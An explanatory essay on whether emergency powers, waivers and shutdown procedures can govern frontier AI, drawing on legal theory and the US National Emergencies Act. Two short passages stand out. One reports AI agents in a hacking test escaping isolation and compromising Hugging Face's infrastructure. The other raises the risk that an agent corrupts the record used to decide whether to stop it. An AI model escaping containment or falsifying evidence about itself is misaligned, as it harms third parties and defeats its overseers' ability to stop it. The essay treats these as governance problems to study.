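# Can rules govern frontier AI in an emergency? Emergency powers, exceptions and shutdown procedures

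## What counts as an emergency, and what it would mean for rules to govern one

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislatures have passed statutes about them, governments have issued orders, and campaigners have drafted treaties. Developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. Most of these rules contain some exception for emergencies. Some create an emergency power, a legal power that becomes available, or widens, only when someone declares or finds an emergency. Others let the people bound by a rule set it aside. The old worry about such exceptions is that a government that believes its survival is at stake has strong reasons to use them, and few people can stop it. With frontier AI, the problem also involves private companies, which own most of the systems and can often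 act on them faster than a ministry can.

### What an authority can halt

A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the weights define the model's behaviour by setting how strongly different parts of the input affect the output. A developer produces them by training, a long computation on many specialised chips in a data centre. Similar chips then run the finished model for its users, which is called inference. Users of a hosted model never hold the weights. They send requests over the internet and receive answers.

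*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three activities an authority could restrict, which are training, inference and post-training, the later modification of an existing model. A ban on training does nothing about a dangerous model that someone has already trained. All three activities need chips, so the paper focuses first on data centres. It rates monitoring and restriction there as technically ready, but says controls built into the chips themselves lack even working prototypes.

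Developers can voluntarily hold back training. In late November 2026, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as the Associated Press reported in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Developers can also control access to a model. A developer that hosts a model can watch how people use it, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The US government's order of June 2026 also targeted access, after which Anthropic took two Claude models offline.

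Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses each of those levers over every copy that anyone downloads. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no one can recall the rest. The damage is limited for now, partly because the largest open models still take considerable resources and expertise to run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore places the risk mainly with well-resourced actors. Open models also trail the best closed ones, by a gap that a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put at less than a year and shrinking. So after an order to withdraw a hosted model, it may be some months before an open model can do the same things.

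An emergency stop is the use of exceptional power to halt or restrict an AI system. The worst case is a model that has spread to personal computers. Barnett and colleagues list shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and pervasive cyber weapons as ideas for further research, but they doubt that any of these would work. The later a stop comes, the more drastic the legal power it needs, ranging from a contract term to cut off a customer to something much closer to martial law to black out a region.

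### Emergencies in fact, in law and in politics

People use the word "emergency" for a dangerous situation, for a legal status and for a political appeal. Each can exist without the others.

A contained emergency occurred in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, escaped isolation and reached the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Stopping the intrusion depended on a private firm's defences, and no emergency law for AI played any part.

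In law, an emergency begins when someone with the authority to do so declares or finds that one exists. Under the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by President*, the special powers Congress has attached to national emergencies take effect only when the president specifically declares one. President Trump declared one over Covid-19 in March 2020, and the proclamation let the health secretary waive certain requirements of the public health insurance programmes and of medical privacy law.

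A government can declare an emergency when there isn't one, or face an emergency without declaring it. President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border in 2019, and President Biden ended it in 2021, calling the declaration "unwarranted". Russia fought the Second Chechen War with extraordinary measures but never declared an emergency, as the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, notes in its final report on human rights in times of emergency. International human rights law is meant to keep declarations tied to real emergencies. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and its *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) requires both a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation" and an official proclamation before a state may depart from its duties under the Covenant.

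The clearest recent example of "emergency" as a political claim came on 2 December 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that AI "is a national emergency" and demanded immediate action. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* introduces the speech as a call on Donald Trump, but the words it quotes address Congress, and "Mr. President" is the customary address to whoever chairs the Senate. A senator cannot declare a national emergency, so the speech created no special powers and imposed no new duties on companies. Sanders wanted ordinary legislation that would ban "superintelligent" systems that surpass human capabilities and pause other advanced systems until new safety rules exist. Common Dreams (2026) reported that he would reintroduce the bill in the session starting in January.

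### Whose survival, and how anyone would know

An existential threat can endanger the survival of a state or of humanity. The Human Rights Committee's test concerns threats to a state. Sanders spoke of "the very future existence of the human race" and had in mind loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

The two fears can give governments reasons to act in opposite ways. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a reason to build faster and drop whatever slows it down, while one that expects humanity to lose control has a reason to stop everyone, including itself. One person can hold both fears. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in the essay that announced the company's delay, and also wrote there that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".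 The fears also differ in how far one state's laws can address them. A state can meet many threats to itself with its own police, army and courts, but a halt in one country leaves the models in every other country running.

Officials act on what they believe about a danger, and they can miss a real one or see one that does not exist. Perez illustrates both errors with the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026 a man caught in an escalator near Boston lay there for more than twenty minutes while riders passed the button, and he later died. But pressing the button needlessly can make riders fall. The evidence is less reliable with AI agents because, as Perez points out, a capable agent may corrupt the record used to decide whether to stop it.

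Sanders's speech is an example of belief under uncertainty. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, the senator cited AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades, along with recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email. Anyone can verify the disruptions, but whether they signal a coming breakdown of infrastructure is a judgement, as is Hinton's estimate. Sanders acknowledged that the critics might be right but argued for acting without proof, saying it was better to be "safe than sorry".

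News reports can also exaggerate a company's warning. Common Dreams wrote that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them. The Associated Press reported that the company had delayed one stage of one model, that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and that Amodei considered a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. An official relying on the Common Dreams report would have acted on a much stronger warning than the company gave.

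### Stopping a system, or setting a safety rule aside

In an emergency, the need to act quickly can conflict with the procedure the law requires. Suppose a model in a commercial data centre begins copying itself to rented servers. The law entitles the operator to a hearing before the state may close the site, and a hearing takes a week. The minister orders an emergency stop, cutting the site's power that night without a hearing.

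Now suppose that attackers are using AI to disable hospital networks, and the only model that can find the weak points in time has not finished its required safety tests. The minister lets the hospitals use it anyway. This is an emergency waiver, in which an official sets aside a safety rule because following it seems more dangerous than breaking it.

The stop overrides protections for the operator and its customers, such as notice, a hearing and the security of contracts, while the waiver overrides the rule that protects everyone else from the model. A legal system can protect one group well and the other poorly, so its emergency stops and its waivers have to be assessed separately. An official who wrongly stops a hosted model can usually restore it, though a hospital that relied on it may have suffered in the meantime. But if a wrongly exempted model leaks, or does damage before anyone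 notices, the harm may be irreversible. One crisis can produce both a stop and a waiver, as when a government closes a model to the public while its own agencies use it with fewer safeguards.

### The forms an exception takes

Either kind of departure can take several legal forms. Take a single rule, that every frontier model must pass an independent test before anyone uses it. The rule could fail to bind in any of these ways:

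- **Exclusion from scope.** The rule never covered military models in the first place. No one has to declare anything, and the exclusion holds in calm times as well.
- **Derogation.** A party departs from its duty within limits that the law itself sets. Under the Covenant a state takes this step unilaterally, but only for a time, and it must tell the other parties what it has done and why.
- **Waiver.** An authority releases someone else from the rule, as the US health secretary could release hospitals from certain requirements in 2020. This is waiver as a legal form; an emergency waiver in the broader sense can use any item on this list.
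- **Withdrawal.** A state leaves the treaty that contains the rule, or a company repeals its own policy. The duty ends altogether.
- **Self-judging clause.** The rule contains an exception for vital security interests, and the party that invokes it claims to be the sole judge of whether they are at stake.
- **Plain disobedience.** Someone uses the untested model with no legal ground, and either hides it or hopes for forgiveness afterwards.

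A derogation leaves others the most to enforce, because the duty survives and the departure must meet its own conditions. A broad exclusion can weaken a rule more than open disobedience does, because disobedience is still a breach that a court or another state can identify.

### Five questions for any emergency provision

The same five questions apply to a statute, a company policy and a treaty. Who decides that there is an emergency? What fact or finding, called the trigger, must exist first? What measures may follow? Who reviews them? How do they end?

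Perez asks something close to the first two, and usefully adds the question of whose knowledge counts. A minister may have the power to stop a model while only the developer's engineers understand what it is doing. If those engineers work for the company that stands to lose from a stop, or if only the minister sees the intelligence, the formal decision-maker may not be the real one.

Under the Human Rights Committee's standard, a state must show that the emergency strictly requires each measure, including how long it lasts, where it applies and what it covers. States may never derogate from some prohibitions, including the one on torture. Some form of review must also remain, because states still owe people an effective remedy. These safeguards are weaker in practice. The Committee complains that governments have failed to give notice of emergencies, and the International Law Association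 found that courts may defer to the executive or reach a case only months later.

Failures in ending an emergency attract the least notice. The national emergency declared in the United States after the attacks of September 2001 was still in force in September 2024, when President Biden continued it for another year. In Nigeria, the legal emergency in three north-eastern states lapsed after the legislature failed to extend it in late 2014, and the International Law Association cites a finding that the lapse had "little to no effect" on daily operations there. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it, would not have cured either problem by itself, because renewal can become routine and officials can keep using the power after it lapses.

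AI law barely addresses these questions. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified when operation may resume.

| Question | The rules govern if | The rules give way if |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A person or body named in advance decides, within known powers | Whoever controls the system or the troops decides |
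| On what trigger? | The decider must point to facts that others can test | The decider's own opinion is enough |
| What measures? | The law lists or limits them, and ties them to the danger | Anything the decider thinks useful is allowed |
| Who reviews? | Someone independent sees the evidence and can reverse the decision in time to matter | Review is absent, purely advisory or too late |
| How do they end? | Powers expire or need a real decision to renew, and practice follows | Measures continue by habit, or outlive their legal basis |

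Rules still govern when an exception is used, as long as its use follows a procedure that somebody other than the decider can enforce. Good behaviour alone is weak evidence that rules govern. A minister who restores a model after two weeks because the newspapers complained has shown restraint, but no rule would require the next minister to do the same. Most real provisions will score well on some questions and badly on others. The trigger and the review matter most, because a decider who need not prove the emergency, and whom no one can overrule, can usually stretch the other limits.

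## The dispute over whether law can control a government in an emergency

Emergencies tend to include something that legislators did not imagine when they wrote the rules. Political theorists have argued for more than three centuries about whether law can control a government in such cases. Some conclude that a government must be free to act without law when its survival is at stake. Others think that law can still govern if it is designed for emergencies. Most of them had wars, rebellions and terrorism in mind, so their arguments need checking before anyone applies them to frontier AI.

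### Acting without a rule

The English philosopher John Locke (1689), in the *Second Treatise of Government*, defended what he called prerogative, "the power of doing public good without a rule". He argued that legislators cannot foresee everything, that a legislature is too large and slow to respond to sudden events, and that applying the law rigidly sometimes does harm. For example, the law protects an innocent man's house, but someone may have to pull it down to stop a fire spreading from the house next door. He concluded that the executive may act where the law is silent, and sometimes against its letter, so long as the purpose is the good of the community.

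Locke also warned that good rulers who use wide discretion well leave precedents, and that worse successors claim the same discretion as a right. The people may then limit the prerogative by law. But where the ruler also controls when the legislature meets, Locke finds "no judge on earth" between ruler and legislature, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means revolt. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross objects that this gives the ruler the benefit of the doubt in every dispute short of revolution.

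The German jurist Carl Schmitt started from a similar premise and reached a harsher conclusion. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception he meant a disturbance so grave that the state suspends its normal law. He argued that no general rule can fully cover such a case, so the rule alone cannot settle whether one has arisen. Nor can anyone list in advance the measures needed to end the danger. In his view, a constitution can at most name who may act. If no one can check that person, he or she decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it, and is therefore the real sovereign, regardless of what the constitution provides for normal times.

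Schmitt later became a prominent supporter of the Nazi regime. Tracy Strong recounts in a foreword to the book that in August 1934 Schmitt published a defence of Hitler's killing of the leaders of the SA, the party's own paramilitary force. His politics do not settle whether his argument is sound, but the argument has a gap, because the fact that nobody can predict an emergency does not mean that one person must both declare it and deal with it.

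The Roman Republic separated the power to judge that an emergency existed from the power to act in it. As the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman (2004) describes in *The Emergency Constitution*, the Senate could propose a dictator, and one of the two consuls then appointed one but could not appoint himself. The dictator had to leave within six months. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and none of them overstayed, though Sulla and Caesar, who later revived the title, did. The Romans had settled in advance who would judge that an emergency existed, who would act and for how long, without having predicted any of these emergencies.

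Schmitt could answer that in a bad enough crisis, whoever commands the army will ignore such arrangements, as Caesar did. But that claim is about who has power. It does not follow from the nature of rules, and whether it is true depends on the country and the crisis.

### Whether judges should step back

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a more practical case for executive power. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) criticises the "strict" view that judges should enforce the Constitution as usual in an emergency, and contrasts it with an "accommodation" view that the Constitution should be relaxed. According to a summary on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, their later book, *Terror in the Balance* (2007), argues that the executive on average judges security matters better than Congress or the courts, and acts faster. The executive will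 still make mistakes, but judges and legislators who try to correct them are, on average, about as likely to make things worse as better. On this view, judges should uphold an emergency measure whenever the government has some rational basis for it, which in practice means nearly always.

Posner and Vermeule do not ask for unlimited executive power. In *The Scope of Deference*, a 2007 post on the blog Opinio Juris, they imagined a scale on which 0 is pure executive government and 100 is pure legislative government. If the United States normally sits at 50, it might drop to 20 in an emergency. Their critics want perhaps 40, or even 60. Posner and Vermeule claim only that nobody has shown 20 to be too low. They call the numbers "silly", but the example shows that the dispute is about how much review should remain.

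Deference to the executive rewards lying. *Terror in the Balance* assumes that the executive uses its better information honestly. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, proposes that judges stop deferring and examine the underlying facts when they have reason to believe that officials are lying about an emergency or have grossly exaggerated it. US judges have not consistently done so. President Trump has claimed that illegal migration amounts to an "invasion". The Cato Institute complains of judicial deference on whether an invasion has in fact occurred, and says at least one judge has treated such issues as unreviewable.

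The case for executive competence is also weaker for frontier AI than for terrorism. An intelligence agency knows things about a terrorist network that no judge knows, but when only a developer's engineers understand a model, a judge who defers to the minister may be relying on what the company told the minister.

The Canadian legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus holds that law should govern throughout an emergency, and that judges, legislators and officials share responsibility for ensuring that it does. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he distinguishes two ways this can fail. In a legal black hole, a statute or a court puts officials beyond the law altogether. In a grey hole, some legal controls remain, such as a hearing, but they are so weak that officials can do much as they please. Dyzenhaus considers grey holes more dangerous because they make the government's acts look legal.

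The British wartime case of *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), which Dyzenhaus discusses at length, shows how a court can keep the form of legal review but remove most of its effect. A regulation let the home secretary detain anyone whom he had "reasonable cause to believe" to be of hostile associations. Most of the judges read this to mean that the minister's own honest belief was enough. Lord Atkin dissented, arguing that a court could examine whether the cause was reasonable. On the majority's reading, a detainee could still bring a case and get a judgment, but had almost no chance of winning. Review of an order to shut down a model would be similarly weak if the court saw only the minister's classified summary.

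Dyzenhaus wants institutions that give review substance, such as specialised tribunals that can see secret evidence. Vermeule replied in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that black and grey holes are unavoidable, because legislators cannot foresee emergencies and judges will not risk blocking a measure that might prove vital. This is hard to dispute as a prediction about judges in the first days of a crisis, but less convincing about the months that follow. *The Bound Executive* (2021) tests the idea of an executive free of legal limits against how countries responded to the pandemic in 2020, and finds that executives were still constrained.

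### Breaking the law openly

If officials do whatever they think necessary in an emergency and judges stretch the law to cover them, the stretched law stays on the books for the next government. To prevent this, Gross proposes that the rule stay absolute and that an official who feels compelled to break it do so openly. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve.

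Gross's test case is a suspect who knows where a bomb is hidden. He assumes the police are certain to torture the suspect, whether or not the law allows it. In his view, a statute allowing torture in extreme cases would corrupt the legal system, but it would be naive to expect the police to refrain. He would therefore keep the prohibition, and officers who broke it would confess and face prosecution, a civil claim or the end of their careers unless the public relented. The public could relent through an act of indemnity, a decision not to prosecute, a jury's refusal to convict, a pardon or re-election. Gross requires explicit approval of the particular act after it has happened, whereas Locke treated the people's consent as general and given in advance. Gross argues that breaking the law remains risky for officials because they cannot know whether the public will approve.

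He finds an example in the undeclared naval war between the United States and France. Congress had authorised the navy to seize only ships sailing to French ports. President Adams ordered captains to also seize ships sailing from them, and Captain George Little took the *Flying Fish*, a Danish-flagged ship on its way from France. In 1804 the Supreme Court upheld damages against Little, even though he had followed the president's orders. Congress repaid him in 1807. Such approval can take far longer. Andrew Jackson paid a $1,000 fine for defying a judge in New Orleans in 1815, and Congress took 29 years to refund it.

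These precedents only partly fit the theory. Little was following orders, and he did not announce that he was breaking the law. Gross also relies on Thomas Jefferson, who bought Louisiana in 1803 even though he believed the Constitution gave the government no power to do so. But Gross concedes that Jefferson admitted this in a private letter. Officials have more reason to skip the public admission than any other part of the scheme. The threat of personal liability has also weakened as a deterrent. Gross notes that the US government now pays almost automatically when a court holds one of its officials personally liable for violating someone's rights.

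Ackerman objects that in a panic the public may cheer officials for breaking the law, and that officials who see that breaking the law is popular may stir up more panic to keep their power. Gross lets the majority judge the lawbreaking, but the majority may be the group that demanded harsh treatment of a minority.

### Making each renewal harder

Ackerman accepts that governments need extraordinary powers after a terrorist attack and concentrates on making them end. Under his proposal, the executive may act alone for a week if the legislature is in session, or two weeks at most if it is not. A simple majority can then sustain the emergency for two or three months. Another two months requires a 60 percent vote, the next two 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent. He calls this rising threshold the "supermajoritarian escalator".

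The table shows the thresholds for a chamber of 435 members, the size of the US House of Representatives, if everyone is present and votes. It assumes that the first approval lasts two months.

| Period after the first vote | Share required | Votes needed | Members who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | More than half | 218 | 218 |
| Months 3–4 | 60 percent | 261 | 175 |
| Months 5–6 | 70 percent | 305 | 131 |
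| Every two months after that | 80 percent | 348 | 88 |

A governing party with 230 seats could start the emergency alone, but it would need 31 votes from other parties for the first renewal, 75 for the second and 118 for each one after that. Ackerman expects an executive that anticipates these votes to use its powers more gently from the start. He also thinks enough representatives would dissent to block a renewal. At the last stage, that would take 88 votes. In the Congress that sat during the attacks of September 2001, 115 representatives voted the way the American Civil Liberties Union wanted on 80 percent of fifteen selected issues. But the same people might vote differently with the president warning of another attack.

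The votes mean little if the government controls the information. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. He also insists that only an actual attack, which everyone can see, can trigger the emergency. Security services always describe threats as serious, and their reports are secret, so a government could otherwise claim a "clear and present danger" whenever it liked.

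South Africa's constitution comes closest to the design. Parliament can approve an emergency and extend it once by simple majority, and every further extension needs 60 percent. Ackerman points out that the African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats (66.5 percent) at the previous election, so it could have met that threshold alone. A fixed limit, by contrast, can force an emergency to end too soon. Poland allows 90 days and one extension of 60, even if the crisis lasts longer, and Ackerman thinks this invites officials to break the law. The US National Emergencies Act already provided a milder form of legislative review, but he thought the act needed "radical revision".

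In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional lawyers Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge replied to Ackerman by objecting to all "talk of leaving the Constitution behind" in times of peril. Ackerman anticipates a related worry, that officials with special emergency powers will start using them for moderate crises. He answers that attacks will come too often for judges to repair the damage between them. He made that forecast in 2004, and his scheme looks less necessary if it was wrong.

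### Deciding before the emergency

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry disputes an assumption that most of these writers share, that an emergency leaves little time to think. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), she argues that governments use this claim to get citizens to hand over their judgement, and that people act well in emergencies when they have done the thinking and practised beforehand. For example, someone trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation can begin at once because others worked out the sequence and the rescuer has learned it well. Scarry's other examples are mutual aid agreements among Canadian communities, the Swiss system of fallout shelters, and the constitutional rule that Congress must declare war.

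Each is a pre-set procedure, meaning that people decide before an emergency who may do what once it begins. On this view, a rule can make a response faster because nobody has to argue about who is in charge. It also gives more people the ability to act. Swiss shelters, for example, protect the whole population, unlike a bunker reserved for the ministers who took the decisions.

Cardiac arrests are similar enough to rehearse, but the first serious loss of control over an AI system may be unlike anything anyone has rehearsed. A practised drill can even make things worse if people follow it in the wrong situation. A rule on who must consent to a war partly avoids this problem, because it applies whatever the war is about. But such a procedure can decay. Congress has not formally declared war since 1942, and American presidents have fought several wars since then.

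### What governments have done with emergency powers

About nine in ten countries now have constitutional provisions for emergencies, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. During the pandemic in 2020, half of the world's national governments declared one at about the same time. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt used six elements of each country's emergency provisions to build an index of how much power those provisions grant, and sorted the constitutions into six types.

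In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined whether governments obey constitutional emergency provisions. They collected 853 declarations and classified 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Schmitt's followers can cite the unlawful declarations as evidence that law cannot control a government in an emergency. But the fact that most declarations complied suggests that constitutional rules do constrain governments, although some rules may have been so loose that they were easy to follow.

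Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that the pandemic changed the pattern, with unlawful emergencies now substantially more likely among democracies. More permissive emergency provisions went with a higher risk of unlawful conduct, which counts against the hope that generous legal powers will keep officials inside the law. Better rule of law also went with a higher risk, possibly because such countries have more rules to break.

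In *Emergencies* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, after controlling for the severity of the disaster, more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Human rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

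This evidence does not show that a stricter constitution would make a given government behave better, because countries choose their constitutions, and whatever leads a country to grant wide powers may also make its government careless or abusive. In the study of 853 declarations, emergencies were also more often unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because the government had one more requirement it could violate. The findings still put the burden of proof on people who say that wider powers bring better protection. However, the data cover floods, coups and a pandemic, and no comparable data exist for threats to humanity's survival.

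### When the threat is existential

Ackerman designed the escalator for terrorism, which can kill enormous numbers of people but does not replace the government with a rival one. He allows that even a grant of unlimited power may be plausible when the state's existence is threatened, and he leaves open whether the escalator suits wars. Loss of control over AI and a hostile state's decisive lead in AI both belong among the threats to the state's existence that he did not design the escalator for.

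The argument for dropping all limits in such a case starts from the premise that any limit on emergency power protects something of finite value, such as a company's right to a hearing. The limit also carries some chance of delaying the measure that would have saved everyone. Call the value of the limit V, the added chance of catastrophe q, and the loss in a catastrophe L. On this argument, the government should drop the limit whenever q × L is greater than V. If L is infinite, that is true for every q above zero, so the government should drop every limit. Abraham Lincoln put a milder version to Congress in 1861, when he asked whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted "lest that one be violated". States make a related argument when they plead necessity to excuse a breach of their duties under international law.

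A government could use the same reasoning to close every data centre without a hearing or to cancel every safety test to win a race. If each policy carries some chance of an infinite loss, both have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation cannot rank them. It also cannot show that a legal limit should be removed, since the hearing might prevent a fatal mistake.

If the loss is huge but finite, probabilities matter again. In an invented example, a minister wants to waive a safety test, and an independent review of the waiver would take a week. The delay would raise the risk of extinction by one in a million. But one in five such waivers is a mistake, a mistaken waiver raises the risk by one in 100,000, and the review would catch it. On average, the review would lower the risk by two in a million and the delay would raise it by one in a million, so a minister who cared only about survival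 would keep the review. If the delay added three in a million, the same minister should skip it. The decision therefore depends on someone's estimate of the probabilities as well as on the stakes, and a minister who is sure a waiver is right is badly placed to estimate how often such waivers are mistakes.

Gross's remedy also depends on people being alive and free to give their approval afterwards. If an official illegally shuts down a model and the danger turns out to be imaginary, the company can sue and voters can punish the official. No one will be left to judge an official who illegally waives a safety rule if the model then destroys humanity. The threat of punishment therefore falls most heavily on mistaken stops, which are the more recoverable error. The exception is a stop that lets a hostile state win, since the survivors might not be free to judge it. In any case, punishment is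 a weak threat to someone who sincerely believes that the alternative is extinction. And a stop that did avert a catastrophe may look afterwards just like a false alarm, so the public could punish the official who ordered it.

Ackerman's scheme has a timing problem. Requiring an actual attack keeps politicians from inventing emergencies, but with some AI dangers the first unmistakable event could leave no chance to respond. A lesser incident might serve as the trigger if the law described it precisely enough for outsiders to check that it had happened. The escalator limits how long an emergency lasts, but it does not stop the executive, which acts alone in the first week, from doing something irreversible. Legislators can refuse to renew a ban on a model two months later, but they cannot recall weights that leaked on the second day because an official had waived the security rules.

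A check on that first act must be in place beforehand, which supports Scarry's approach and Dyzenhaus's insistence on substantive review. The law could let one official order a short, reversible halt alone but require a second, independent person to agree before anyone waives a safety rule. That person would need to see the evidence first and be free to refuse, or the second signature would itself be a grey hole.

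## The US National Emergencies Act and how its limits have worked

The National Emergencies Act has given the United States a pre-set procedure for emergencies since 1976. It governs how a president declares a national emergency, how long the emergency lasts and how Congress can end it. The Act does not define an emergency, and the emergency powers are in other statutes.

### What Congress required in 1976

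In 1973 a special Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, as Becky Little recounts on History.com. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the banks in 1933 and Harry Truman another in 1950, during the Korean War. Richard Nixon had added two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the economy in 1971. Hundreds of statutory powers depended on a national emergency, so a president could in principle use the 1933 emergency for purposes unrelated to banks.

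The Act ended all four emergencies and set a procedure for later ones. The president must declare the emergency, publish the declaration in the government's official journal and name the statutes he or she intends to use. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) also lists a duty to record the rules issued under those powers. The emergency expires after a year unless the president publishes a renewal. The Act also let Congress end an emergency early by concurrent resolution, which needed a simple majority in each chamber and no signature from the president.

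The Act therefore settles who decides, which measures may follow and how the emergency ends. But it has no trigger beyond the president's declaration, and it does not provide for courts to review that declaration.

### How a simple majority became two thirds

Congress's power to end an emergency by simple majority lasted seven years. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the House of Representatives had voted on its own to cancel the government's permission for an immigrant to stay. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Concurrent resolutions skip the president, so Congress later replaced them in the Act with joint resolutions, which a president can veto. A president will usually veto an attempt to end his or her own emergency. In practice, Congress now needs two thirds of each chamber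 to end one (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

If every member votes, ending an emergency over a president's veto now takes 290 votes in the House, up from 218, and 67 in the Senate, up from 51. Thirty-four senators can therefore keep an emergency in force. Ackerman's escalator would instead make an emergency easier to end the longer it lasted.

The first serious test was the 2019 border emergency, which President Trump declared to pay for a wall that Congress had repeatedly refused to fund. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, notes that unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low. Trump said, "I didn't need to do this", and explained that he wanted to build the wall faster. Majorities in both chambers voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress could not override him.

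In February 2025 Trump also declared an emergency over drugs crossing the northern border and imposed tariffs on Canadian goods. The Senate voted 51 to 48 to end that emergency in April 2025, and the House passed its own resolution in February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026) predicted another veto. A joint resolution did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed it.

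### Routine renewal

The yearly expiry date has been an equally weak limit. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put the number of emergencies in force at 48. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), another Iran emergency technically lapsed because the White House published its renewal two months late, in 2018. Presidents have kept renewing it, and the Brennan Center still lists it as in force.

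Each of these declarations can unlock many powers. The Brennan Center for Justice's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and their Use* (2018) lists 137 that a president can unlock alone and 13 more that need Congress's approval. Diamond reports that nearly 100 have no meaningful condition except the declaration. For example, Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 on the ground that the country produced too little energy, while his administration tried to stop new wind power. The declaration still unlocked a waiver of limits in the Defense Production Act, because the waiver requires only that a national emergency exist.

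Presidents used to show more restraint than the Act required, but they did so out of habit, and the Act gave Congress few ways to restrain a president who abandoned that habit. According to Diamond, Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside economic sanctions law in the first year of his second term as any of his predecessors did in four or eight years.

### What the courts enforce

Courts often refuse to decide whether an emergency is real, treating this as a political question for the president and Congress. They are more willing to decide whether a statute allows what the president did. The Act makes this easier by requiring the president to name the statute being used, so the president has to defend the measure under that statute's wording.

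The leading case on presidential power in an emergency is older than the Act. In April 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that sorts presidential acts into three categories:

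- **Congress has authorised the act.** The president's power is then at its greatest, because it includes whatever Congress can delegate.
- **Congress has been silent.** The president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- **Congress opposes the act, openly or by implication.** The president can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away, and will usually lose.

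Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to handle strikes and had declined to authorise seizures. He also warned that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

Presidents now try to get into the first category by citing a statute, most often the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It was the sole or main basis for 65 of the first 71 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act. IEEPA applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. After declaring an emergency, the president may investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Presidents have mostly used IEEPA for sanctions.

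In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from every trading partner, at rates that reached 145 percent on most Chinese goods. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that IEEPA lists nine kinds of action and never mentions tariffs or duties. The government could not identify any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. No earlier president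 had used IEEPA to impose a tariff in half a century.

Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a president who claims an extraordinary power to point to clear authorisation from Congress. The government argued that emergency statutes should be exempt because Congress writes them broadly to deal with the unforeseen. The three justices rejected that exception, citing Jackson's warning. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of IEEPA was enough without the doctrine.

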